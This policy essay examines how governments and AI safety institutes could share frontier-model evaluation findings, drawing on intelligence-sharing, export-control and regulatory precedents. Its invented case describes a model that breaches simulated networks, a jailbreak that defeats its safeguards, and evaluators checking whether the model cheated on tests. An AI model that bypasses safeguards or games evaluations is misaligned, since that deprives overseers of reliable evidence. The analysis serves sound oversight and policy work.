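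Requiring a unanimous vote to admit new members protects trust, because no government has to share secrets with one it didn't want in the group. It also lets one member keep out a good candidate over an unrelated quarrel. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) counts 42 states and the EU as participants. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, although many more countries have built export controls in that time. Automatically admitting any government that meets the criteria would be fairer and faster, but a government can have a good law and a ministry that leaks secrets. For a group of five, slow growth is a smaller problem than admitting a government that leaks. The members should worry if a capable evaluator is still outside after several years, or if a member hasn't sent a result in twelve months.

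*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) suggests tiered membership. Core members would see most of the information and accept limits on what their institutes do, while outer members would see less and keep more freedom. The outer tier has to offer enough to make countries want to join. The Australia Group lets outside countries declare that they follow its rules, but only Kazakhstan has done so. Brockmann thinks one reason may be that the arrangement looks like second-class membership.

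The group also needs rules for members that leave. Under UKUSA's security rules, which the NSA later released as *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), the duty to protect the intelligence never expired, even after a leak in the press. A permanent duty would be excessive for a hacking score that an open-weight model will match within months. A departing government could instead delete its files and stay silent about each part of a result until that part's review date.

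### What members must share, and how soon

The International Network's members promised to share results only "as appropriate". Under UKUSA, by contrast, each side promised to give the other its communications intelligence "without request and as a matter of routine", according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. The main agreement allowed exceptions only if one side asked for them and the other agreed. The appendices extended the duty to methods and techniques, though neither side had to reveal where it had collected its raw material.

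Automatic sharing helps a partner that doesn't know what to ask for. It also makes it harder for a government to withhold results that embarrass its own companies. The British and American codebreakers did not need permission from the people whose messages they read, but an institute that promised to share everything would break its promise the first time a developer's contract forbade it. Its partners could also receive far more material than they had time to read. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates produce such low-value noise and can still leave out the people who most need the information.

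A better rule would list the findings that members must report and set two deadlines. The list might include a model completing an attack that no earlier model had completed, or giving a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. Members would send a short alert within 24 hours and a full report within five days. A single short deadline would produce bad reports because evaluators need time to find out whether the model cheated, but waiting for a single long deadline could use up half the time before release.

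If the rule is failing, alerts will tend to arrive on the morning of a release. Another bad sign would be many months without a reportable finding from anyone's tests, even though new models keep appearing.

### Originator control

Under the strictest form of originator control, a recipient must ask the supplier's permission every time it wants to share information further. This reassures the supplier, but a Canadian official who wants to brief the health ministry at midnight has to wait for somebody in London to answer.

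The Traffic Light Protocol avoids most of these requests because the supplier decides in advance how widely recipients may share information. FIRST (2022), the association of incident response teams that maintains the protocol, defines four labels. Red information is only for the people in the exchange. Recipients may share amber information within their own organisation and with clients who need it, and green information within their wider community. Anyone may share clear information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* also lets the supplier add restrictions, and requires recipients to get explicit permission before sharing more widely than the label allows. CISA, the American cyber security agency, adopted the current version in November 2022, according to its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Definitions and Usage*.

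The protocol's main lesson is that officials will use a rule they can remember. An AI group could label each part of a result separately, using red for transcripts, amber for detailed scores, and clear for the headline finding from the day of release. But a label doesn't encrypt a file or check who opens it. FIRST also does not intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information laws, according to HKCERT's *New Traffic Light Protocol standard released after five years*, so a member should check whether a journalist could obtain a red file by requesting it.

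AI evaluations differ from cyberattack reports in who owns the information. A company that reports an attack on its own network can usually decide who hears about it. An evaluator's transcript also contains the developer's secrets, so the evaluator's permission to share it may not be enough.

The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) offer a more flexible rule for onward transfers. Before approving an export, a government can either get an assurance that the buyer's side will ask before sending the goods to a third country, or satisfy itself that the recipient government would control any re-export under the same guidelines. An AI group could likewise let one member pass a file to another without asking the original supplier, provided both members follow the same rules. The supplier would lose some control but answer fewer requests.

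Any version needs an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a ministry could know that its hospitals were in danger and not be allowed to warn them. If the supplier doesn't reply within, say, twelve hours, the recipient could issue protective advice without identifying the source or the model. The 1946 rules had a similar exception for wartime. An official could give a particular item to someone without clearance, but had to reword it so that nobody could trace it to intercepted messages.

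### Developer consent

A developer that dislikes a sharing rule can respond by giving less access. Araujo and colleagues describe a trade-off for companies, which want to avoid different requirements from different countries but also want to know that their trade secrets are safe. A company might be happy to give Britain access to a model with its safeguards switched off, but hesitate if four more governments would read the results and one of them was home to a competitor.

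But a developer that can block any result will be tempted to block the bad ones. Suppose an institute tests ten models in a year and finds two of them dangerous. If the developers block those two reports, the other members receive only the eight reassuring ones and conclude that nothing is wrong. They might have been more careful with no reports at all.

There are several possible rules between a full veto and no say.

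| Rule | What the developer controls | What speaks for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to each result | Whether anyone else sees it | Developers keep lending models | Bad findings disappear |
| Consent in advance | The list of recipients and types of result, fixed before testing | No argument during an emergency | The list covers only harmless material |
| Right to remove secrets | Technical details, but not the conclusion | The warning always gets through | Disputes over what counts as a secret |
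| Right to comment | Its own reply | Quick, and catches mistakes | Developers may lend less |

An institute with little bargaining power may have to settle for asking the developer's consent to share each result. Consent in advance is better for urgent findings, because the developer signs before anybody knows what the tests will show. The developer can still insist on a narrow list of what can be shared, but it can't draft that list to exclude a particular embarrassing result.

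The right to remove secrets should cover technical details that can be trade secrets, such as the design of a model's internal tools, but not conclusions, such as the finding that the model can break into a defended network. Companies will stretch the definition of a secret. A success rate on a hacking test reveals something about a developer's lead, for example, so its lawyers could call the rate commercial information. Someone other than the developer and the evaluator should decide what can be removed, such as a lawyer with security clearance whom both sides have accepted beforehand. If that person hasn't ruled within 24 hours, the conclusion should be shared.

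A right to comment gives developers the least power, but it is still useful because they know their own systems and may notice that the institute tested the wrong version or that a broken tool ruined half the runs. An institute that offered only this right would need another way to keep developers interested, such as unusually good advice on their safeguards.

The most workable rule probably combines these. In its access agreement, the developer would agree that named governments receive the conclusion and scores of any test with a reportable finding. It could ask for trade secrets to be removed, and the institute would need its separate consent to share transcripts or exact prompts, the material most useful to a competitor or an attacker. The institute would send the first alert without waiting for anyone, so the developer could not veto the warning.

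The group could weaken any remaining veto by telling its members which tests each institute has finished, even when it can't share the results. In the earlier example, members would know that ten tests had been done and two reports were missing, and they would ask about those two. A developer could hide the pattern by also blocking some good results, but then it would lose the benefit of sharing them. The list would have to stay confidential because the name of an unannounced model is a secret.

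Developers might also shop around for the institute with the weakest sharing rule. The Australia Group addresses a similar problem with its "no undercut" policy. When one member has refused an export licence, another may approve essentially the same sale only after consulting the first. Evaluators could agree that if a developer rejects the standard sharing clause with one institute, the others will consult that institute before accepting weaker terms.

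This remedy would be weaker for AI. A member of the Australia Group can forbid a company to export a chemical, but most evaluators can't force a company to give them access to a model. The export policy also lets each government approve the sale after consulting, and members learn of a refusal without necessarily getting the intelligence behind it. If CAISI stayed outside the agreement, American developers could work with CAISI alone and refuse all other evaluators.

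In the 2026 dispute over Britain's access, the White House could reportedly stop developers from sharing models they were willing to share. The rules should therefore give the developer's home government the same deadline for objections as the developer. Otherwise the government could hold up sharing for as long as it liked, even if the developer met its deadline.

Members may still have a veto in practice after abolishing it in the rules. To detect this, they could check once a year whether bad results take longer to arrive than good ones, and whether the wording gets softer between an evaluator's first draft and the final report.

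### Clearances and secure systems

UKUSA's 1946 rules limited intelligence to people who needed it for their work and whom officials had formally briefed on its source ("indoctrinated"). Britain and the United States each ran special security checks on these people and kept complete lists of them. Each told the other which departments received the material and roughly how many people in each could read it. They also sent each other their security regulations before issuing them. An AI group could easily copy this exchange of regulations. Two countries' clearances are never identical, but each country can read the other's rules and object before any files are shared.

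Supervisory colleges deal with the same problem through a test of equivalence. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, a bank supervisor from outside the EU may take part in a college only if all the EU authorities involved consider its confidentiality rules equivalent to theirs. An authority that receives information from another member state's authority may send it outside the EU only with the express agreement of the authority that supplied it and, where appropriate, only for the purposes that authority agreed to. Regulators therefore already exchange companies' secrets across borders without identical laws.

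Bank supervisors can order a bank to produce its records, and each oversees part of the same bank, so each has something to offer the others. An AI group would lack both advantages. Even with them, cooperation between bank supervisors can fail when they most need it. Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together for years on the banking group Fortis. When it collapsed in 2008, the Dutch state bought the Dutch businesses and Fortis broke up along national lines. An AI group might share routine results successfully for years and still stop cooperating over the first finding that gave one member an advantage.

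The members also have to choose where to keep the files. Five Eyes countries could use their existing classified systems, but Germany, France and Japan would need another arrangement. A new shared system would include everyone, but a single break-in could expose every member's files. The safest choice for transcripts is often to leave them on the supplier's computers and let named visitors read them there. The supplier can log every page they open, and there is no second copy to steal. But visits take time, and visitors can't easily run new analyses on files that have to stay on the supplier's computers.

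If the system is too awkward, people will go around it. Officials may start describing transcripts over ordinary phones. Another risk is that the only people with clearance may be analysts who can't interpret the transcripts.

### Permitted uses

Some people could use a shared file for purposes the supplier never intended. The UKUSA agreement barred sharing intelligence with any ministry, office or person likely to let it reach someone who could use it for commercial gain. This was stricter than forbidding commercial use, because it kept the material away from the people most tempted to misuse it. An AI group could similarly keep transcripts away from trade ministries and from officials who fund national AI companies.

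The companies took a different approach. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use it only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing safety evaluations or looking for weaknesses in their own systems. The Forum reports concrete safety improvements from the first year, but it is describing its own project and gives few details.

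A closed list is easier to police than a general promise to use information responsibly. But it can leave out sensible uses that nobody thought of, so members need a quick way to add them. For example, a member government might learn that a model leaks data and decide not to buy it. This protects the public, but the developer loses a contract. The rules should probably allow it, as long as the member doesn't pass the finding to a rival bidder.

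Offensive use is harder to control. A transcript of a successful attack could help an intelligence service break into a foreign network. The NSA helps to test American models, so the people who evaluate a model may work in the same organisation as those who might want to use it as a weapon. The members could ban offensive use, but they would have no good way to detect a breach, because governments keep such operations secret. Keeping the units that carry out attacks off the list of readers would be more realistic. A member with its own access to the model could still discover the same technique, and the group's rules would not cover that.

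### When a member is also a regulator

Araujo and colleagues ask how information about models will move between an institute that only does research and one inside a regulator. The EU's AI Office was the only early institute they studied whose work fed explicitly into regulation. A finding from another government could lead the European Commission to investigate a developer, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer might therefore ask Britain not to share anything with the EU.

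Article 78 of the Act would protect much of what the AI Office received. It requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as investigations, national security and classified information. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess a risk or exercise their powers, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The European Commission's *Recital 167* gives the aim as trustful and constructive cooperation between authorities.

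Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in countries outside the EU, where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. They must first have a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection. The arrangement can cover two or more parties, so one agreement could serve a whole group. But UK AISI and CAISI are not regulators, so a drafter would need legal advice on whether the rule covers them or whether the UK and US governments would have to name another body as the recipient.

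Confidentiality doesn't settle the developer's main worry, because the AI Office could keep a finding secret and still use it to start an investigation. Article 78 doesn't forbid that, and it doesn't affect the authorities' duties to exchange information and issue warnings. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 from the regulators' side, arguing that it looks balanced but creates a structural imbalance in practice. The post proposes giving regulators access on terms that are both confidential and enforceable.

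The simplest option is to leave regulators out. Developers would speak more freely, but the group would lose the EU, whose market developers can hardly ignore. Alternatively, the AI Office could let its safety staff read the files but not its enforcement staff. Outsiders couldn't easily check that the two were kept separate, and a safety official who learns of a serious danger may have a duty to tell a superior.

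A third approach would let the regulator treat a finding as a lead but not as evidence. The AI Office could read the group's warning and use its own powers to question the developer or request access to the model. It could not put the group's transcript in a case file without the consent of the supplier and the developer. This is probably the best compromise, because it protects the files without asking a public authority to ignore a danger. However, a developer that receives unusually precise questions from Brussels will guess where they came from, and it may say less to the institute next time.

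France or Germany could join the group without the AI Office, but this would not avoid the problem, because national authorities exchange information with the Commission under the same Act. The rules should therefore state which French or German office receives a file and whether it may send the file to the Commission.

### A common report format

The International Network has already recommended which test details to record, so the group mainly needs a front page that every member can read quickly. The page should list those details, the label and review date for each part, and what the developer has consented to.

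The UKUSA agreement called for uniform technical terms but let each country keep its established words if everybody on both sides already knew the equivalents. British and American officials also expected to revise their standards. They spent the ten years after the agreement drafting and changing its appendices, according to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*. An AI group could likewise put token limits and test settings in an appendix that evaluators can change without asking ministers.

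A longer template would make results easier to compare, but it would take longer to fill in and could soon be out of date if it described last year's tests. The form needs another line if recipients keep asking for the same missing detail, and it has too many lines if most of the boxes contain "not applicable".

### Penalties for breach

The obvious precedent for cutting off an ally is New Zealand in the 1980s. UKUSA grew to include Canada in 1948 and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). In February 1985 David Lange's government refused a visit by the American destroyer USS Buchanan because Washington would neither confirm nor deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut the flow of intelligence to New Zealand and, the following year, suspended its security obligations to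 the country under the ANZUS treaty.

The United States used intelligence as leverage over New Zealand in a dispute about defence policy. New Zealand had not leaked anything, and its membership of UKUSA did not protect it. The case is therefore weak evidence that the threat of suspension prevents leaks. By most accounts some cooperation on signals intelligence continued, perhaps because New Zealand's listening posts were useful to its partners, which suggests that a member with nothing to contribute is easier to punish. Most members of an AI group would have neither a frontier developer nor a listening post to offer.

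No wording can stop a powerful supplier from behaving this way. The members could still agree to give written reasons for a suspension and to review it after a fixed period. They could also keep sending urgent warnings to a suspended member, since its hospitals did not cause the suspension.

Penalties for real breaches should depend partly on whether the member admits them. If every leak led to expulsion, an official who had emailed a file to the wrong address would have good reason to keep quiet. A member that reports its mistake within a day might lose access to transcripts for a month, while one that hides it might lose access for a year. The group should also agree beforehand that an accused member can't vote on its own case. If nobody ever reports a lost file, members are probably concealing mistakes, because any group of governments will occasionally lose one.

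### Domestic oversight

The British and American governments agreed not to tell any third party that UKUSA existed, and they did not release its text until 2010. That secrecy would work badly for an AI group, because developers need to know the rules before they lend a model, and voters can't object to a group they have never heard of. Its members could publish their agreement and keep only the evaluation results secret.

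Somebody outside the institutes also has to see how they use the results. A parliamentary committee has democratic authority but may lack clearances and technical staff. An inspector with full access can check individual files, though the public has to trust the inspector. It would make sense for the inspector to read the files and for the committee to receive a yearly count of alerts, refusals and breaches.

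Originator control can obstruct oversight. If an inspector counts as a third party, a government can refuse to show the inspector a foreign file because the supplier hasn't agreed. The rules should name each country's inspector as an authorised reader from the start, so that oversight committees don't first learn from newspapers about findings withheld from inspectors.

### A dangerous capability ten days before release

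An invented case shows how these rules would work together. Arden, Brice, Corran and Delmar have formed a group. Arden and Corran have strong evaluators, and Delmar's member is an AI regulator. A developer based in Brice has lent Arden a model that it plans to release in ten days.

On Monday, day 0, the model breaks through a well-defended simulated network in 4 of 10 attempts. A simple jailbreak produces the same behaviour with the safeguards on. Arden's evaluators spend the evening reading transcripts to check whether the model cheated, and tell the developer what they found.

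On day 1 Arden sends the other three governments a five-sentence alert that names the model and gives the score but leaves out the jailbreak. The result is preliminary, and Arden labels it that way in the alert. The developer objects to sharing it for that reason, but the group's rules don't let the developer block the alert. If the developer had a veto, Corran and Delmar might not learn of the danger until after the release.

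On day 2, Corran wants to check the result. With 4 successes in 10 independent attempts, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from about 17 to 69 percent, so the true rate is very uncertain. The developer agrees to let two Corran testers work on Arden's computers, and they complete the attack in 5 of 10 further attempts. The combined result is 9 in 20, with an interval of about 26 to 66 percent. The rate is still uncertain, but it is now much harder to blame the finding on a mistake by Arden.

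On day 3 the developer sends back Arden's draft report with its trade secrets marked for removal. Among them are a description of an internal tool and the success rate. Arden removes the description but wants to keep the rate. On day 4 the lawyer whom both sides accepted months earlier decides that the rate can stay.

The full report is due on day 5, a Saturday, so the rules work only if someone in each capital is on duty that day. All four governments receive the conclusion and the scores. The developer has agreed to let named experts from Brice and Corran read the transcripts on Arden's system. Only the developer receives the working jailbreak, because nobody else can repair the safeguards.

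Delmar's regulator reads the conclusion on day 6 and uses its own legal powers to ask the developer in writing what it plans to do. The developer complains that Arden has exposed it to an investigation. Arden can reply that Delmar has used the finding only as a lead, as the access agreement allows, but Arden may still find it harder to borrow the next model.

On the same day, Brice's military asks its country's experts for notes on the attack. They refuse because the unit isn't on the list of readers. Brice can still ask the developer for the model and run its own tests, so the rule protects Arden's files without preventing Brice from learning the technique.

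The developer delivers a repair on day 7. Arden tries the jailbreak 30 times, and it fails every time. That is encouraging, but after so few attempts, the jailbreak could still work up to about one time in ten. Arden's testers have only three days left to look for another jailbreak.

By day 8 the developer has to decide whether to release the model, and the group can't make that decision for it. Brice or Delmar could intervene if their own laws allow it, but the other members can only give advice. The developer decides to release the model on time but to give only approved customers access to its hacking abilities.

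On day 9 the members tell their hospitals and power companies to install certain updates within 24 hours, without naming the model. That afternoon a journalist asks the developer about "the 45 percent result". The transcripts are evidently still secure, since the journalist has only a figure from the scores. But about 60 officials have seen the scores, and each member now has to check its list of readers. The members may never find the source. The developer will consider the leak when it decides whether to lend Arden another model.

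The model goes on sale on day 10. The label on the headline finding changes to clear, and Arden publishes the finding that morning. The transcripts stay red, with a review date in six months.

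## Passing findings to governments outside the group

In the invented case, the four members warned their own hospitals a day before the model went on sale, while every other country had to wait for Arden's announcement on launch day. A small group can do more for other countries without sending them its transcripts. It can remove the dangerous details from a finding, withhold them until they matter less, announce that a model has passed an agreed level of capability, or contact the countries most at risk. Some technical methods might also let a foreign government check a finding without seeing the data behind it.

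### Summaries and delayed reports

A sanitised summary is a version of a finding without the details that would help an attacker or a competitor. Writing one takes more than deleting the commands. Suppose Arden's testers had noticed that the model usually got in through outdated remote-access software. A foreign hospital could use that information to decide what to update first, but an attacker could also use it to decide where to look. Arden could bury the item in a list of ten updates, though the hospital's staff might then install the other nine first. Arden should probably name the software if its maker has already published a fix. If there is no fix, Arden should tell the maker and give everyone else general advice, such as switching off unused remote access.

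Leaving the model's name out of a warning often hides very little. If only one developer has announced a launch that month, any reader can guess which model the warning is about. Leaving out the name protects a secret only when the public doesn't know that a new model is coming.

On November 9, 2026, the French presidency announced the Paris call for AI safety and security, which could put such summaries in one place. Evaluations would cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six governments that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and counts ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, while Libnanews counts seven companies.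 The companies also agreed to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings.

A public directory would suit a ministry that has no evaluator and belongs to no group. But the French announcement set no timetable or penalties, and it is unclear who would decide which results are sensitive. If the developers decide, they could fill the directory with flattering results. None of the six governments appears to have Britain's access to unreleased models, either. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took part in the meeting and offered UK AISI's expertise, but Britain isn't among the six signatories.

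A group can also release a fuller report later, once the developer has repaired the safeguards or open-weight models have caught up. The report would come too late to serve as a warning, but a new institute could still learn from it how to run such a test and interpret the results. Its staff might wonder whether whoever supplied the report had edited it before releasing it.

The supplier can remove that doubt with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. Arden could publish the fingerprint on day 5 and the report six months later, and any government could then confirm that the two match. If the report is very short, Arden should add some random text to it so that nobody can guess the wording and test the guess.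 A match shows that Arden hasn't changed the report since day 5, but not that the report was honest in the first place.

### Threshold notices and direct warnings

A threshold notice is a message telling other governments that a model has reached a predefined level of capability, such as breaking into a defended network without help. It reveals no technique, and recipients can decide beforehand how to respond.

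Chance makes these notices less reliable than they sound. Suppose governments want to hear about any model that succeeds in at least 30 percent of attempts, and evaluators send a notice after 3 or more successes in 10. If the attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 25 percent would trigger a false notice 47 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 percent would go unreported 17 percent of the time. With 50 attempts and a trigger of 15 successes, those error rates fall to about 25 and 5 percent, but the test requires five times as many attempts. A group could send a provisional notice after ten attempts and confirm or withdraw it after fifty.

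For some countries, a private warning would be more useful than a general notice. Moldova was under a large cyberattack, most likely carried out with the help of AI, when its president, Maia Sandu, joined an online meeting of more than 30 governments on October 28, 2026. According to Deschide.md's *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate, în urma atacului cibernetic*, she stressed that states need to cooperate on access to defensive tools and expertise. She is not reported to have asked for evaluation results. But a government that had watched a model carry out similar attacks in a test could have told Moldova privately which systems to protect first, adding only the risk that one more recipient might leak the information.

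The weakness of direct warnings is that the group chooses whom to warn. Its members will think of friendly governments first, and an intelligence service may prefer that a rival's network stay vulnerable. The group's rules could make warning the default for any country whose essential services are at risk, and require a written reason for leaving a country out.

Britain has begun to build a relationship through which it could pass such warnings to Norway, which is not in Five Eyes, the G7 or the International Network. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of November 12, 2026, ministers committed to explore closer work between UK AISI and its counterpart, AI Norway, including sharing best practice on testing and knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks. The two countries' cyber security agencies would share practice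 on cyber risks.

A bilateral arrangement like Britain's with Norway is a good way to share findings with one capable ally. Repeating it for a hundred countries would be slow, and the countries that most need the findings have the least to offer in return. The British-Norwegian statement also covers joint development of military AI, so a developer might reasonably ask whether the Norwegians who hear about its model also work on weapons.

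### Checking a finding without seeing the data

A government that receives only a summary has to trust whoever wrote it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. They don't appear to have published how these methods work or what they have achieved, so there is no evidence yet that one government could use them to check another's finding.

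One tool that could serve this purpose is the secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides programs and data even from the computer's owner. Suppose Kenya wants to try its own questions on an unreleased American model. Kenya encrypts the questions, and the developer encrypts the model. The processor then issues a signed statement of which software the enclave is running, and both sides check it before handing over their keys. Inside the enclave, the model answers the questions and a program marks the answers. Only the score comes out, so neither side sees what the other supplied.

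Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker. Kenya also needs to know that the model in the enclave is the one the developer will sell, which is hard to confirm if the model stays on the developer's servers after release. Kenya also can't tell from a score whether the model cheated. It could run a second program inside the enclave to look for cheating, but in the International Network's third exercise, automatic graders disagreed with human ones in about a quarter of cases.

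Attacks on simulated networks would be harder to run in an enclave than a list of questions, because they involve many machines and enormous numbers of tokens. A spot check may be more practical for these tests. Suppose an institute has 200 transcripts and publishes a fingerprint of each. A vetted outsider then picks 20 at random and reads them on the institute's premises. If the institute has misjudged 20 of the 200, the sample has about an 89 percent chance of including at least one of those 20. One outsider sees a tenth of the transcripts, which a developer may accept more readily than sending all of them abroad.

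Similar methods could help governments monitor how companies train models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating.

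### Tiers in the International Network

The International Network is one candidate to write the summaries, send the notices and run the checks, though so far it mostly compares test methods. Before the Network first met in November 2024, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed dividing the Network's members into tiers.

Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares. In return, they would have to maintain strong cybersecurity and help run the Network. Associate members, whose governments had only begun work on AI safety, would join working groups and see selected material, but not vote. Observers could include other countries, universities, companies and international organisations, which would advise on particular projects. A small secretariat would have permanent places for the countries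 with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and one to three rotating places for other core members.

Core membership would not guarantee access to secrets. IAPS advised against sharing developers' confidential information or access to unreleased models across the Network, because this might be unsafe even with some core members. It thought methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. An associate would therefore miss some votes and some ordinary results, but most core members would not see the most sensitive transcripts either.

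IAPS also suggested that a more developed Network could have a clearing house with secure procedures for exchanging information, as financial intelligence units do. A clearing house would help outsiders more than the tiers would, since it could receive a full file from one member and send different versions to the others. The Network doesn't appear to have adopted either idea.

### A technology stability board

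In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested an international body for AI safety modelled on the Financial Stability Board, whose chair, Andrew Bailey, had warned the G20 about frontier AI. A few days later Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts. Solomon said a "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they are supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

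The financial board monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, but leaves bank inspections to national regulators. A technology board that copied it would collect findings from national institutes, compare them and recommend action. A board that tested models itself would need the developers' consent and, after September's dispute over British access, probably the White House's as well.

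The more modest version has advantages for countries outside the small groups. The financial board includes both the United States and China, and it consults many non-members through regional groups. A technology board could pass on summaries through similar groups without needing to hold any transcripts. But its recommendations would depend on what its members chose to tell it.

Canada has struggled to turn the idea into an organisation. Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* reported that when reporters asked Solomon in September whether the country was leading the effort, he pointed to domestic legislation and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reported that on November 18 Carney was still warning about the lack of global governance.

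On December 3, Solomon said Canada wanted to "set something up very quickly" but did not confirm that anyone would create the global safety board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Days earlier, an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, which the government called AI-enabled, had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. Canada already belongs to Five Eyes, the G7 and the International Network, so membership of small groups does not guarantee safety.

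### The Call for Control

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway and Finland launched on September 21, 2026, has wider support. Under its text (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026), companies would accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and "trusted evaluation". UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

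Leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed the declaration at its launch. The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The UN secretary-general welcomed the declaration, but according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the United States and China did not join it. Britain was not an original signatory either, so the declaration launched without the United States and Britain, the two governments with the best-known access to unreleased models.

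The text includes a threshold clause but doesn't specify who would tell the institution that a model had crossed a threshold. For an unreleased model, usually only the developer and one or two public evaluators could do so. If the institution can't require them to report, it would learn of the danger when everyone else did and would have nothing urgent to convene about.

Thirty governments can't hold an emergency meeting about an AI model without the press finding out, so the invitation would amount to a public announcement. It would be wise to call a meeting only over a finding that the supplier is ready to publish, and to leave the details with the evaluators. The governments would also need to know what they were meeting to decide. If the developer plans to release the model in ten days, they will achieve little by only expressing concern.

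The campaign has grown since its launch, and by October 22 it had the support of 30 countries and the European Commission, according to Sabah's *Bakan Fidan, "Sınır Yapay Zeka Modellerinin Kontrolü" toplantısına katıldı* (2026). Leaders from 31 countries took part in its first online meeting on October 28, where Sandu spoke. Experts from interested countries were then to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. By early December those discussions had produced no publicly known design for the institution. Meanwhile, five of the Call's original signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the Paris call, whose public directory is a more definite idea than the institution.

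### An agency on the model of the IAEA

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed the most detailed plan. His International AI Agency would have three tasks modeled on the IAEA's: setting safety standards, monitoring whether countries and companies follow them, and spreading the benefits of AI through research, training and computing power. The last task is meant to give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

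Belfield would build the agency in five stages. First, national institutes would test the frontier models. Second, they would set up ways to exchange data and test together through the International Network. Third, governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits. Fourth, monitoring would begin, which could start with checks that companies had published what they promised and later include trials of remote cryptographic methods. Inspectors would enter data centres only in the fifth stage. Governments have started the second stage. They have tested together but have no publicly known secure way to exchange files across the Network.

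He expected the early test results to go to partners in confidence, and probably to the public with some details removed. A mature agency could add evidence from its own monitoring, so it would depend less on what governments volunteer than the other proposed bodies would. The real IAEA uses both its own inspections and intelligence from its members.

Belfield answers three common objections to the comparison. Critics point out that governments disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is, and he replies that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. Others object that AI is software and can't be counted like uranium, and he answers that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips that very few companies make. He also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 members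 now belong to it.

The answer about data centres is the most important one, and it holds only if the best models keep needing more computing power than almost anyone can afford. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his case. Chip monitoring also reveals little about what a finished model can do, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

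To persuade countries to join, he proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries whose AI regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would be a stronger incentive than any other available, but it builds on existing chip export controls, so the United States would have to use its own controls on behalf of an international body.

| Proposal | Members | Powers | How findings would move | Weakest point |
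|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered International Network | Core countries, associates and observers | Guidance and joint projects, with votes for the core | Most shared material to the core, some to the others, secrets outside the Network | Politics can override the entry criteria |
| Technology stability board | Undecided, discussed with G7 ministers | Testing before release, or recommendations only | Undecided | The board it copies doesn't do the testing Canada wants |
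| Institution in the Call for Control | UN member states | Setting standards, enabling verification, convening states | Someone reports a crossed threshold and states meet | Nobody has a duty to report |
| Belfield's agency | States that want advanced chips and a share of the benefits | Standards, monitoring and, later, inspections | Results to partners in confidence and to the public with redactions, plus the agency's own monitoring | It needs American chip controls and Chinese consent |

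### Whether tiers shut countries out for good

Countries in an outer tier may suspect that they will never leave it. The Australia Group, which has admitted only two new members since 2007, gives them reason to worry. The IAPS design would also keep part of the hierarchy in place by giving Britain and the United States permanent seats, however well other institutes performed. IAPS expected some resentment, since a formal rank may not match what a country thinks it deserves.

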